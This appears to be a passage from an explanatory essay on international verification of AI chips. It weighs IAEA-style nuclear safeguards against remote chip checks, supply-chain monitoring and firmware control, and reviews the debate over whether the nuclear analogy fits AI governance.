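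The rules would go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold set today would have to come down by a factor of 27 after three years to cover equally capable models. An international board that took years to agree on its first threshold might not be able to revise it annually.

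Suppliers may also refuse to have their own data centres inspected. American AI companies guard their models closely, and Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose could leak sensitive information and would give up the American lead. They wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. An international body that inspected only importers would be easier to set up, but it would invite the complaint India made against the IAEA.

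The case for an international body is weak if checks only establish where chips are, since the supplier wants to learn about smuggling quickly. The case is much stronger for checks on how chips are used, because those expose commercial secrets and recipients have more reason to care who sees the results. Responsibility could also be shared. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body, the major states, or both could oversee the production of trusted hardware. An international body could begin by certifying the devices and leave routine checks to national authorities.

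A trusted inspection body could establish the facts about a data centre, but its members would still have to agree on a response. Brundage, who supports such a body, points out that "bombs are still falling" even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran.

### How chips differ from reactors

A computer in one country can check a chip in another every hour, so remote checks avoid the cost of sending inspectors and much of the intrusion. But the recipient cannot supervise these checks as closely as it could a visiting inspector, a drawback that also arose in the dispute over Nvidia's H20.

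There are also far more AI chips to track than there were reactors under early safeguards. The IAEA's safeguards agreements covered 78 reactors in 1970, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these chips to their corporate owners, but its survey of large data centres located only 15 percent of the total. Chips are also easier to hide than reactors. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

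Losing one chip matters much less than losing a reactor's plutonium, so chip inspectors can tolerate more errors. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, whereas a reactor may run for decades, so a supplier that started tracking every new chip would gradually cover most of the world's computing power, even if it never found all the old ones.

New chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium was, because few companies make them. In the 1960s a government that disliked American conditions could look for uranium in several other countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitoring production is feasible.

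Software updates have no good equivalent in the history of nuclear inspections. General Electric could not change the reactors at Tarapur from California after it had handed them over. A chip vendor can use updates to fix security flaws years after delivery, though not flaws in the hardware itself. It can also use them to add a reporting function that the buyer never agreed to. The buyer therefore needs some control over later firmware as well as a chance to examine the chip on arrival.

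Governments also disagree more about what chip checks should prevent than they did about nuclear inspections. Nuclear inspectors knew roughly how many kilograms of plutonium a bomb needed and could weigh the material. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harm in advance. An inspector might measure exactly how much computing went into a model and still not know whether the model was dangerous.

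The purpose of a check also affects who has reason to support it. American export controls are mainly meant to keep computing power from China, while an agreement on superintelligence would be meant to protect everyone, including China. A recipient could reasonably welcome inspectors who verify such an agreement and resent inspectors who enforce export controls, even if both used the same equipment.

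### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Researchers and AI company leaders also apply the nuclear comparison to AI in general, not just to chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have pointed to the IAEA as a model.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that basing AI policy on nuclear policy is conceptually flawed, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* made an early version of this case in 2023, after industry leaders had compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war. It argued that the parallel was distorting the debate about regulation.

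The objection is strong against an agency that would license AI in general, because hospitals, banks and schools use AI for purposes unrelated to weapons. It is weaker against checks on large clusters of advanced chips, which are expensive, physical and made by a few firms. Brundage defends this narrower comparison between nuclear technology and computing power as better than many people believe.

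Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, studied three types of nuclear arms control agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than problems that states had already managed. Much of that preparation was still needed two years later, when Baker and colleagues judged that determined states could probably get around both built-in chip features and separate monitoring devices until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblowing and staff interviews were closer to being ready.

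*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 IAEA tools individually for use on AI. This is more useful than judging the whole comparison between nuclear and AI verification as right or wrong, because a method such as sealing equipment may work just as well in a data centre, while one that relies on detecting radiation will not.
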